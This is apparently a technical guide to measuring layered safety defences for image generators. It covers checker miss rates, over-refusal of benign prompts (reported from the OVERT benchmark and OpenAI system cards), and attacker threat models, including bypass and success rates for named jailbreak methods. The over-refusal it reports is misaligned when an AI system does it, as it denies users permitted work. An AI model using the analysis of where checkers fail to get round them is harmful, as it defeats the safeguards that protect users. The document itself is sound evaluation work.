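OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) contains enough joint results to test the multiplication rule. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images that break its policy, and generated 3,112 images in the model's standard mode. Its grader, which takes the consensus of ten judgements, classified 685 as unsafe. OpenAI then scored two layers on those 685 images. The prompt layer consists of classifiers that can refuse a request before generation, and the image layer is a reasoning model that examines the finished image.

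The image layer caught 598 of the images and the prompt layer caught 529. Together they caught 658, so both must have caught 598 + 529 − 658 = 469. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Image layer catches | Image layer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt layer catches** | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| **Prompt layer misses** | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| **Total** | 598 | 87 | 685 |

Both layers missed 27 of the same unsafe images, compared with about 20 if their misses were independent (685 × (87/685) × (156/685)). The image layer catches 87.3% of all the unsafe images, but only 129 of the 156 (82.7%) that the prompt layer missed. The lower figure describes its performance in the live service, where it checks only what the prompt layer has passed.

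The two layers' errors are weakly correlated, with ρ at about 0.08. Multiplying their miss rates predicts a combined detection rate of 97.1%, close to the actual 96.1%. A gap this large would turn up in about one test in twenty even if the layers were independent. One layer examines the text and the other the picture, which may be why they share so few errors. But OpenAI pooled all its policy categories, so the 27 misses could be spread across many categories or concentrated in one where both layers are weak.

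The count of 27 also depends on the grader. If the grader wrongly passed 1% of the other 2,427 images, the set would contain 24 more unsafe images. The layers might have missed many of these too, so the true number of undetected unsafe images could be nearly twice as high.

#### The same prompts in thinking mode

OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before producing an image. So few of the images were unsafe that OpenAI repeated the prompts to get a larger sample, for a total of 6,944 images.

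| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Misses predicted by independence | 20 | 56 |
| Combined detection rate | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe-shown rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

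The layers missed 3.9% of the unsafe images in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. The prompt layer's detection rate fell most, from 77% to 48%. Since the prompts were the same in both modes, this layer probably gave most of them the same verdicts, but different prompts led to unsafe images. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and this probably works best when the harm is obvious from the prompt. The remaining unsafe images would then come mostly from prompts that are harder to recognise as harmful.

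Users would still see unsafe images about equally often in the two modes, because the unsafe-shown rate is the product of two shares:

unsafe-shown rate = (unsafe images / all images) × (undetected images / unsafe images).

The rate of undetected unsafe images is 22.0% × 3.94% = 0.87% in standard mode and 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84% in thinking mode. The generator made fewer unsafe images in thinking mode, which offset the weaker detection. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.3 percentage points for standard mode.

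The two rates have different denominators. The detection rate measures how well the checkers handle the unsafe images they receive. It may fall when a developer improves the generator, even though users are no worse off, so it is a poor basis for comparing services with different generators. The unsafe-shown rate allows that comparison if both services receive the same prompts. Neither of OpenAI's figures estimates how often ordinary users see unsafe images, because OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke such images.

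The result also depends on whether the tester counts images or prompts. Standard mode had one image per prompt, while thinking mode had more than two on average. If each of the 58 undetected images came from a different prompt, 1.9% of the prompts in thinking mode produced an undetected image. A comparison by prompt would therefore need the same number of attempts in both modes.

OpenAI's headline measure is "safe output", the share of images that the grader found acceptable or that the layers caught. It was 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. A system that blocked every image would score 100%. OpenAI doesn't report a false block rate, which would be the share of the test's acceptable images (2,427 in standard mode and 6,480 in thinking mode) that the layers would have blocked.

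### Removing one layer at a time

Incremental detection is the share of unsafe items that one layer catches and all the others miss. For OpenAI's prompt layer in standard mode it is 60 in 685, or 8.8%, and for the image layer it is 129 in 685, or 18.8%. The same counts show what would happen if OpenAI removed a layer:

| Layers in use | Undetected unsafe images | Unsafe-shown rate |
|---|---|---|
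| Both | 27 | 0.87% |
| Image layer only | 87 | 2.8% |
| Prompt layer only | 156 | 5.0% |
| Neither | 685 | 22.0% |

The prompt layer caught 77% of the unsafe images, but the image layer would have caught most of those anyway. The prompt layer is still valuable because removing it would more than triple the unsafe-shown rate.

Incremental figures don't add up to the pipeline's total. The two layers' figures sum to 189 images, while the pipeline caught 658, because the 469 images that both layers caught don't count towards either. In a pipeline with many layers, two nearly identical nudity checkers would each have an incremental detection close to zero, and someone reading the figures might remove both. The tester should therefore also compute the results with each pair of layers removed, which takes only a few more lines of code once the log exists.

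Each layer also adds false blocks, which the tester should report alongside the layer's incremental detection. In the 100-request example, the prompt checker catches 3 unsafe images that the image checker misses, but it also blocks 3 acceptable images that the image checker passes. The image checker also adds 3 catches, but only 2 false blocks.

Removing a layer also lowers the pipeline's total false block rate, which makes the comparison uneven. Without the prompt checker, the example pipeline wrongly blocks 3.75% of acceptable images instead of 7.5%. An operator willing to accept 7.5% could lower the image checker's threshold until the pipeline reached that rate again, and the image checker might then catch some of the 3 unsafe images that only the prompt checker had caught. Evaluators can test this with the saved scores, without another run.

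### Layer order

If every layer only passes or blocks, and each always receives the same input, the order doesn't affect which requests the pipeline blocks, because a block from any layer is enough. The order does affect running time, so it makes sense to run a word list that takes a millisecond before a language model that takes more than a second.

The order of the layers also affects how many catches a live log records for each one. In OpenAI's standard mode, a log of which layer blocked first would show 529 of the 658 catches (80%) for the prompt layer and 129 for the image layer. Yet when both layers examine every unsafe image, the image layer catches more. An operator who relied on such a log might spend money improving the wrong layer.

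A layer that alters what the next one receives can change the outcome. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven components, including one that adds an instruction to the prompt and another that tries several versions of the prompt with some characters changed. They treat the same components in a different order as a different system. From separate tests of each component, they estimated that the stack would refuse 60% of benign prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Their estimates of how many attacks would get through were also too low, wherever the data were precise enough to show a difference.

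### Model-side safety and prompt rewriting

You can't use the log to predict the effect of changes to the generator, such as concept removal, so each version of the generator needs its own run and its own judge labels. Reusing the seeds as well as the prompts across versions removes some of the chance variation.

OpenAI's two modes show how far off an estimate can be without the second run. In standard mode, the layers missed 3.9% of unsafe images. Thinking mode produced 464 unsafe images, so a tester who applied the standard-mode miss rate would have predicted 18 undetected images and an unsafe-shown rate of 0.26%. The actual count was 58, more than three times as many.

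Prompt rewriting can also affect the results. Some services use a language model to expand short prompts before they reach the generator, and the rewritten text may leave out something unsafe or make a vague request more explicit. A prompt checker placed before the rewriter checks the user's words, while one placed after it checks the words the generator will use. To compare the two positions, the tester should log both versions of the prompt and the checker's result for each. Testing without the rewriter requires another run because the images will change.

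The number of runs is still manageable. Testing four guidance strengths, each with and without rewriting, takes eight runs of the generator. If every run logs the results of four checkers, each of which can be included or left out, the results cover 8 × 16 = 128 pipelines.

*InGuard*, from a team at Alibaba, compares two complete pipelines. The conventional one has a prompt classifier and an image classifier. The other has a classifier that reads the generator's own encoding of the prompt, a step that edits this encoding if the prompt looks risky, and a detector that can stop generation partway through. The team tested both on five recent open generators with 10,000 prompts.

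With no defences, 43% to 56% of the images were unsafe, depending on the generator. The conventional pipeline reduced this to 1.2% to 3.0%, and InGuard reduced it to 1.2% to 2.1%. The two were nearly equal on safety, but InGuard blocked or altered far fewer acceptable images.

These results don't show which part of InGuard produced the improvement. The team acknowledges that it compared whole systems and didn't match their thresholds. Part of the difference in wrongly affected images may come from a stricter prompt threshold in the conventional pipeline. To separate the causes, the team would have to run InGuard without the editing step and then without the detector, with every version set to the same rate of wrongly affected images.

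The InGuard team chose a useful measure for pipelines of this kind. They took requests for which both the prompt and the undefended image were safe, and counted the share that the pipeline either blocked or changed in meaning. A vision-language model judged whether the meaning had changed. A false block rate would miss these changes, which matter because a generator with model-side safety may return a picture that differs from what the user wanted.

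### Defences that act only on flagged requests

Some defences do nothing until another component flags a request. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, describe one that needs no access to the inside of the generator. (This is a third Zhang team, separate from those behind T2I-RiskyPrompt and TwoHamsters.) The system first generates an image as usual, and NudeNet checks it. If NudeNet flags the image, DiSCO adds words to the end of the prompt and tries again:

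1. A language model proposes possible next words for the prompt.
2. The generator makes a rough image for each proposal, using only four denoising steps.
3. CLIP compares each rough image with reference images that people have labelled, 25 of them safe and 25 unsafe.
4. DiSCO keeps the four proposals whose images are most like the safe references and least like the unsafe ones, and repeats the process until it has added twelve tokens (words or parts of words).
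5. The generator makes the final image from the best extended prompt.

To score a defence like this, the tester has to decide how to count requests that the defence didn't act on. Zhang and colleagues use the full set of prompts both before and after applying the defence. If NudeNet didn't flag a prompt, they count it as safe both times, and they divide by the total number of prompts.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, 76.7% of the 812 MMA-Diffusion prompts (about 623) produced an image that NudeNet flagged. With DiSCO, 50.6% (about 411) did. Dividing by only the 623 flagged prompts would give a rate of 66% with DiSCO. Both calculations are valid, but the 66% should be compared with a starting point of 100%, not 76.7%. InGuard also uses a narrower denominator for its editing step, which made between 30% and 68% of unsafe images safe among the prompts that its classifier had flagged. That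 range excludes unsafe images from prompts the classifier missed, so it can't be compared with DiSCO's full-set rates.

#### Chance improvement on the second attempt

A prompt that produced an unsafe image once may produce a safe one the next time, even with no defence. Any defence that selects requests by their first image will therefore appear to work to some extent. Zhang and colleagues tested a closely related effect with 340 prompts whose first images NudeNet had flagged. When they added random words to these prompts, 73.2% of the new images were still unsafe, compared with 63.1% when DiSCO chose the words. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came from trying again with random extra words, and the rest from DiSCO's search.

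A fair test of such a defence needs a control that reruns the generator with the original prompt and a new seed. If DiSCO makes one final attempt, the control should too.

This also complicates Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that DiSCO is most effective as a complement to other defences. Averaged over four attacks, DiSCO reduced the flagged share on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 67.1% to 46.2%, a drop of 21 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms. On the same model with ESD, the concept-removal method, it reduced the share from 11.7% to 4.8%, a drop of 7 points, or 59%. The relative reduction was larger with ESD, but the absolute reduction was smaller.

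The larger relative reduction with ESD may also be partly due to the second attempt. A defended generator produces fewer unsafe images, and those it produces are more likely to be flukes that a second attempt wouldn't repeat. The random-word test covered only the undefended generator, so repeating it with ESD would help settle the question.

#### When the trigger is also the judge

DiSCO acts only when NudeNet flags an image as unsafe, and NudeNet also scores the results. If NudeNet misses an unsafe image, DiSCO leaves that image alone, and the test counts the prompt as safe both with and without DiSCO. The reported improvement can therefore be too large.

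Suppose that 500 of 1,000 prompts produce unsafe images, NudeNet flags 400 of them, and the defence makes 200 of those 400 safe. The reported unsafe rate falls by half, from 40% to 20%, while the true rate falls by two fifths, from 50% to 30%. The second judge therefore needs to score every image, including those that never triggered the defence. DiSCO's reference images don't have this problem because people labelled them.

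Using one detector for both jobs also hides the most obvious alternative, which is to block every image the detector flags. A service that already runs NudeNet on every image could do this, and its unsafe rate as scored by NudeNet would be zero, compared with 46.2% for DiSCO. DiSCO's advantage is that it gives an acceptable picture to some users who would otherwise get a refusal. The most informative test would compare a pipeline that blocks an image as soon as it is flagged with one that tries DiSCO first, checks the new image and blocks it only if it is still unsafe. The tester would measure how often each pipeline shows an unsafe image and how often it leaves the user with nothing.

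The extra attempt takes time. If *t* is the normal generation time, *s* is the time for the search and the final image, and ρ now stands for the share of requests that the system flags, the average time per request is

*t* + ρ*s*.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, *t* was 2.8 seconds and *s* was 72 seconds on an older data-centre graphics card. If the service flags 1% of requests, the average rises only to 3.5 seconds, but a flagged request takes about 75 seconds. On a test set of attack prompts with 67% flagged, the average would be about 51 seconds. The tester should report the flagged share and the delay for flagged requests separately, so that an operator can calculate the average for its own traffic.

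## Measuring what the defences cost ordinary users

A safety pipeline can fail someone with an acceptable request by refusing it, returning a picture that doesn't match it, or taking much longer. Developers can reduce one of these problems by making another worse. For example, a service that edits suspicious prompts instead of refusing them may have a false block rate of zero and still give people pictures they didn't ask for. Testers therefore need to measure all three problems on the same set of acceptable requests.

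### Why image-quality scores miss refusals

Developers often score a defence by the quality of the images the defended model produces. CLIPScore, a popular measure, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the image, usually multiplied by 100. A refused request has no image to score, and how the tester handles refusals can greatly change the result.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, ran several prompt checkers on ordinary photo captions. One of them, GuardT2I, let only 27% of the captions through. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average CLIPScore of 27.5 without a checker and 21.6 with GuardT2I, where a black image stood in for each refusal. The score fell by about a fifth, although the checker had turned away nearly three quarters of harmless requests. The same data can give three very different scores:

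| Treatment of refused captions | CLIPScore with GuardT2I |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | about 27.5 |
| Score the black image | 21.6 (published) |
| Score them as 0 | about 7.5 |

Both estimates assume that the accepted captions would score the same as the full set. On that assumption, the black images must have averaged about 19 points. For checkers that seldom refuse, the published averages fit a value near 0 better, so it's unclear whether every refusal received the same treatment.

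The simplest rule is to count every refused acceptable request as a failure. If *f* is the false block rate and *q* is the share of displayed images that match the request, then

usable rate = (1 − *f*) × *q*.

In an invented example, pipeline A refuses 12% of acceptable requests, and 90% of the images it shows match the prompt. Pipeline B refuses 2%, and 84% of its images match. B's usable rate, the share of acceptable requests that produce a matching image, is 82%, and A's is 79%. A looks better if the tester scores only the displayed images. If the tester grades how well each image matches on a scale, each refusal gets a zero and the average covers all requests.

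Generators make mistakes even without defences, so the tester should run the same requests through the undefended generator and report the drop in success rate. Some image-stage refusals disappear on a second attempt with a new seed, so the tester should count first attempts and report successful retries separately.

### OVERT and borderline requests

Photo captions rarely come close to breaking a policy. Cheng and colleagues built OVERT, their benchmark of wrongly refused prompts, from requests that do:

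1. They started with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, from a language-model dataset called WildGuardMix. GPT-4o sorted the questions into nine categories.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into image requests and wrote variations. For violence and discrimination, where the original questions were too mild or too silly, it wrote new prompts from a template.
3. Gemini discarded the prompts it judged harmful, and another program removed near-duplicates.
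4. The team gave each remaining prompt to Chameleon-7B, an open model from Meta, eight times, and kept the prompts that it refused often enough.

This left 4,600 benign prompts. One asks for a bloody dagger in a stage production of *Macbeth*, and another for a school nurse handing out pamphlets about safe sex. Gemini then rewrote a sample of 1,800 as harmful requests, for example by placing the dagger beside a body at a crime scene. After filtering, 1,785 of the harmful requests remained.

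Selecting prompts that Chameleon refused raises the refusal rates of any system that tends to refuse the same kinds of prompts. The selection was also much stricter for illegal activities, where Chameleon had to refuse a prompt in all eight tries, than for self-harm or sexual content, where one refusal in eight was enough. A higher refusal rate for illegal activities than for self-harm may therefore come from how the team chose the prompts.

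The team tested five systems on the 1,800 benign prompts and their harmful counterparts, but used a sample of only 100 per category for ChatGPT. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or the judges found the image harmless.

| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
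| FLUX1.1-Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

The last column depends heavily on the judges having seen the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues withheld it, the safe share rose from 19.5% to 70.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 82.5% to 92.0% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. Some refusals in the benign column may also have been correct. Depending on the system, the judges rated 5% to 11% of responses to benign prompts as harmful images, which an image checker should block.

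#### How firm the trade-off is

Cheng and colleagues found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.898 between how often systems refuse benign prompts and how often they respond safely to harmful ones, which they call a fundamental trade-off. The figure appears to come from twenty points, one for each of five systems in each of four broad groups of categories. Recalculating it from the published category rates gives about 0.91. Using only the five systems' overall averages gives 0.70.

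The lower figure is mostly due to DALL-E 3's API version, which refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro and also handled harmful ones more safely. An operator choosing among those three would not have had to accept more refusals of benign prompts to get better safety. That trade-off is much stronger when an operator adjusts the threshold of a single checker.

#### The reversal for illegal activities

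Two systems refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones about illegal activities. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the benign prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. In one pair of prompts, a system refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic scene of people planning them in a warehouse. Cheng and colleagues suspect serious flaws in how the two systems decide what to refuse.

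Prompt selection may explain part of the reversal. The benign prompts in this category were all ones that Chameleon had refused eight times out of eight, while the harmful versions didn't have to meet that condition. With 100 prompts per set, ChatGPT's 7-point gap is within the margin of error, but FLUX's 14-point gap is too large to be chance alone.

These results describe old products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's standard image generator in March 2025 but kept DALL-E as a separate option. OpenAI has since replaced that newer generator too. The other three models date from 2024, so their rates shouldn't guide a purchase today.

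### Refusals by the chat model

DALL-E 3 refused nearly three times as many benign prompts in ChatGPT as it did through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters in both, with stricter settings in ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also puts a chat model between the user and the generator that can refuse requests itself. An outside tester can't easily separate the two causes.

OpenAI could separate them for the next generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the filters alone with the filters plus refusals by the chat model:

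| | Filters only | Filters and chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results that were safe | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Share not over-refused | 0.941 | 0.856 |

The chat model's refusals cut the unsafe share by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the over-refused share from 5.9% to 14.4%. Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in a safety test, so there would be many more wrongful refusals for each unsafe image avoided.

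Few developers publish both how often their defences fail to stop forbidden images and how often they block harmless prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers only prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images. It gives the shares of these prompts that ended in a safe image, a block or an unsafe image shown to the user. Like the Images 2.0 card, it has no false block rate, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI now blocks fewer harmless prompts.

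### Rewriting prompts to avoid refusals

Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite benign prompts so that systems would be less likely to refuse them. Gemini sometimes added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, which usually kept the prompt's meaning, and sometimes replaced the sensitive words, which often changed the meaning. People judged that the rewrite kept the original meaning for 66% of the sexual-content prompts and 44% of those about illegal activities.

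The usable-rate rule shows whether the rewriting helped. The estimates below multiply the share of rewritten prompts that each system accepted by the share that kept their meaning:

| System and category | Refused before | Refused after | Usable before | Usable after (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3, sexual content | 68% | 51% | 32% | 33% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, sexual content | 37% | 7% | 64% | 62% |
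| FLUX1.1-Pro, sexual content | 62% | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| Imagen 3, illegal activities | 48% | 2% | 52% | 43% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, illegal activities | 74% | 3% | 26% | 43% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro, illegal activities | 73% | 46% | 28% | 24% |

Refusals fell in all six cases, but users would have been clearly better off in only one. These estimates probably overstate the benefit, because the rewrites that kept the sensitive words were also the most likely to trigger a refusal. The estimates also don't account for any mistakes the generator makes in following the prompt.

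### Measuring damage to the image

Defences that change the generator rarely refuse anything, so their cost is mostly in the pictures. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The tester runs a large set of generated pictures and a set of real photographs through an image-recognition network, then compares the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of the features it produces for the real set (*r*) and the generated set (*g*):

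FID = ‖*μ*ᵣ − *μ*g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σg − 2(ΣᵣΣg)^½).

A lower FID is better. The formula doesn't use the prompt, so the FID would stay the same if a generator swapped the pictures for two prompts.

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, but only as a single similarity score. Question-based tests check the details. For "two red vases on a table", the tester asks a vision-language model whether the picture contains vases, how many there are and what colour they are. The score is the share of correct answers. TIFA, a widely used test of this kind, has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. GenEval is smaller, with 553 prompts, and checks objects, colours and counts.

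*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports all four measures for versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different model-side defences. The last column shows the average share of prompts that still produced nudity, as judged by NudeNet, across four sets of attack prompts and the sexual prompts in I2P.

| Version | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval | Nudity |
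|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 67.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 | 59.8% |
| RECE | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 | 18.1% |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 | 7.4% |
| Yousaf and colleagues' method | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 1.2% |

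DES lowered the TIFA score by 4.7 points, a relative drop of 6.2%, and by 13.0 points on questions about food. Judged by FID and CLIPScore alone, it seemed to do almost no harm. Its FID was better than the undefended generator's, and its CLIPScore was only one point lower and stayed about the same across categories, even for food.

CLIPScore ranks the defences in the table in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between Safe Latent Diffusion and DES, so the case against using it for ranking is weaker. However, it can make a large loss look minor. AdvUnlearn's CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 23.9, while its TIFA score fell by 13 points. FID is more misleading because it ranks DES above the undefended generator.

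The question-based tests can also rank defences differently from one another. STEREO scored nearly 7 points higher than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but more than 7 points lower on GenEval. A tester should pick questions that resemble what the service's users ask for and report the results by type of question.

#### Why the details go wrong

Several of these methods retrain the generator's text encoder. Yousaf and colleagues suspect that retraining squeezes the embeddings of harmless prompts together, so that the generator has more trouble telling them apart. They measure the spread of *B* prompt embeddings *z*ᵢ around their mean *z̄*:

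*S* = (1/*B*) Σ ‖*z*ᵢ − *z̄*‖².

With DES, the spread shrank to 80% of its original value overall and to 68% for food prompts. Across TIFA's categories, more shrinkage went with larger losses (a correlation of −0.86). That alone wouldn't show that shrinkage causes the damage, but the team also changed the training. Adding a penalty for lost spread to DES raised its TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding a rule that kept similar prompts close together raised it to 76.0. With both, it was 75.4, which is the version in the table. (They call this method SAGE, but it has no connection with the layered safeguard design of the same name.)

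The team's own method did less well on another generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it lowered the TIFA score by 3.4 points instead of 0.9 and left an average nudity rate of 12.2%. A tester should therefore repeat the fidelity test on the generator that the service will use.

### Editing flagged prompts instead of refusing them

SafeGuider, the defence that Qi and colleagues propose, uses the text encoder without retraining it:

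1. A small classifier reads the embedding of the marker that the encoder places at the end of the prompt. This embedding summarises the whole text.
2. If the safety score is above 0.5, the generator runs as usual.
3. Otherwise, SafeGuider tests how much the score improves when it removes each word or part of a word.
4. It searches combinations of removals until it finds a shorter prompt with a safety score of at least 0.8 and a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The generator then draws that prompt.

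Qi and colleagues measured the effect on benign requests with CLIPScore, LPIPS (which measures how different a picture looks from a reference picture) and the share of requests that produced an image. On one set of captions, SafeGuider produced an image every time and had a CLIPScore of 27.50, against 27.52 for the undefended generator.

The 100% success rate is a poor measure of how well SafeGuider serves ordinary users, because it is designed to return a picture even when it has removed part of the request. The share of benign captions it flagged is more useful, at 0.70% on that set and 0.15% on another. But these were ordinary captions, and the classifier had trained on others from the same source as the first set, so it could wrongly flag borderline requests much more often. A tester should run it on prompts like OVERT's and have people check whether each edited request still produces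 what the user wanted.

The LPIPS results are also weak evidence. The reference was the photograph that came with each caption, but many different pictures could fit the same caption. Even the undefended generator scored 0.708 on one set, and ESD, which changes the model's weights, scored 0.713. Comparing each defended image with the undefended generator's image from the same prompt and seed would better isolate the defence's effect.

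Like DiSCO, SafeGuider mostly delays people whose prompts it flags. Generation took 65.0 seconds per prompt without it and 76.9 seconds with it. When the search ran on every prompt, generation took 87.6 seconds per prompt, so the search adds about 23 seconds. The average delay of 12 seconds suggests that about half the prompts in the timing test triggered the search. The average would be much lower on ordinary traffic, where far fewer prompts would be flagged.

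### Uneven false blocks

A low overall false block rate can hide a high rate for a minority of users. If 2% of a service's acceptable requests are medical and it blocks 40% of those but only 1% of the rest, its overall false block rate is 1.8%, even though a medical illustrator would find the service nearly unusable.

OVERT provides some evidence of differences between subjects. Comparing two systems within a category avoids most of the problem with the selection thresholds, because both systems receive prompts from the same set. These are the benign refusal rates for the two versions of DALL-E 3:

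| Category | Through the API | In ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individual privacy | 7.5% | 88% |
| Public information about organisations | 22% | 91% |
| Copyright | 5.5% | 47% |
| Violence | 15% | 34% |
| Sexual content | 34% | 36.5% |
| Self-harm | 9% | 10% |

ChatGPT's extra caution mainly affected prompts about privacy and copyright, and hardly affected those about sexual content or self-harm. The privacy prompts include requests for James Bond's driving record and the visiting hours of Buckingham Palace. Some of the copyright refusals may reflect a stricter policy rather than an error, because OVERT treats educational use of protected works as acceptable. Cheng and colleagues show that testers can change OVERT's rule by editing the instructions used to generate the prompts, for instance to allow only works by dead authors.

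OVERT has no separate category for medicine or art. Qi and colleagues include some benign prompts close to these subjects, such as a training simulation for treating gunshot wounds and bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", but don't score them separately. An operator with many medical or artistic users needs its own prompt sets, with requests such as surgical diagrams, breastfeeding guides and classical nudes.

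Evidence on whether defences affect some groups of people more than others is mostly anecdotal. For example, the Stable Diffusion checker wrongly flagged images of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but not Joe Biden. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that Google's Gemini refused to generate images of white people but accepted similar requests for other groups. OVERT's discrimination prompts mention many groups, but the published results don't give a refusal rate for each group.

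Matched prompts are the best way to measure differences in false block rates between groups. The tester writes a set of acceptable prompts, such as "a couple kissing at their wedding", and changes only the group named in each. Telling a false block rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,100 prompts per group if each group's prompts are unrelated to the other's. Matching usually reduces this number because much of the variation between prompts cancels out.

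The same design works for languages and dialects if fluent speakers check that each version means the same thing and sounds natural. The tester should score the prompt checker separately from the finished images. A generator that understands Swahili less well than English will produce more mismatched pictures in Swahili even with every checker switched off. Comparing the results with those from the undefended generator avoids blaming the defence for these mismatches.

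## Testing against users who try to get round the defences

Some users try to get past the checkers after a refusal. How often they succeed depends on the defences, but also on what the users know, how many attempts they make and what they learn from each refusal. A tester has to set the same attack conditions for both pipelines before comparing them, or the result may reflect the effort put into each attack.

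### Defining the attacker

Security engineers call a description of the attacker a threat model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates are comparable only if they rest on compatible threat models. In their version, a threat model has a rule for what counts as success, a range of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. The policy already supplies the first two. For the conditions, a tester might write profiles like these invented ones:

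| | Casual user | Persistent user | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the published rules | the kinds of checker in use | copies of the checkers and their thresholds |
| Attempts per request | 4 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feedback | one standard refusal message | which stage refused | each checker's score |

Attackers in the test should get the same feedback as users of the live service. If the service gives the same message for every refusal, a test that shows attackers each checker's score will make the pipeline look weaker than it is.

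The underlying requests also have to break the policy, because an attack that gets an acceptable request through hasn't defeated the defence. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity from an earlier benchmark. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two.

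#### The same budget for every pipeline

Most of the evidence on attack budgets comes from language models, but the arithmetic is the same for images. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, 392 independent tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

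Changing the budget can even reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two attack methods, "rewriting" and "DeepInception", on 50 harmful requests to the language model Vicuna. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception was allowed one. DeepInception led by 66% to 16% when each was allowed up to five. The second test also gave rewriting fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The paper ran each test only once and doesn't claim statistical significance.

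To compare defences, the tester gives the same attackers the same budget against every pipeline. The budget should count every submission, including refused ones. If it counted only finished images, prompts refused before generation would not use up any of the attacker's budget. A service that returns four images per request gives the attacker four chances per submission, so the tester should record both submissions and images and state which was equal across pipelines.

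Attackers who make the same number of submissions may put in different amounts of effort. One may spend a minute on each attempt, while another runs a second AI model for hours between attempts. Testers should also record how long each attacker works and how much computing they use. If the live service suspends accounts after repeated refusals, the test can include that rule, but testers need to report how much of the protection comes from suspensions and how much from the checkers.

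### Bypass rate and attack success rate

The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that pass every checker, whatever the image shows. The attack success rate is the share that pass every checker and yield an unsafe image. For *N* adversarial prompts, in the notation used earlier,

bypass rate = Σ *C*(*p*) / *N*

attack success rate = Σ *C*(*p*) × Judge(*D*(*p*)) / *N*.

Jin and colleagues measured both. They took 400 harmful prompts, 50 from each of eight categories, and left out copyright because human annotators would have struggled to verify the results. They then applied five published attack methods. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, MultiHeaded checked the images and GPT-4o was the judge. The first three columns of figures below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the last gives the range across all seven generators with published results.

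| Attack set | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Human-verified success rate | Attack success rate, seven generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% | 1.75–6.00% |
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% | 4.75–8.25% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% | 6.75–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.25–5.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 0.50–0.75% |

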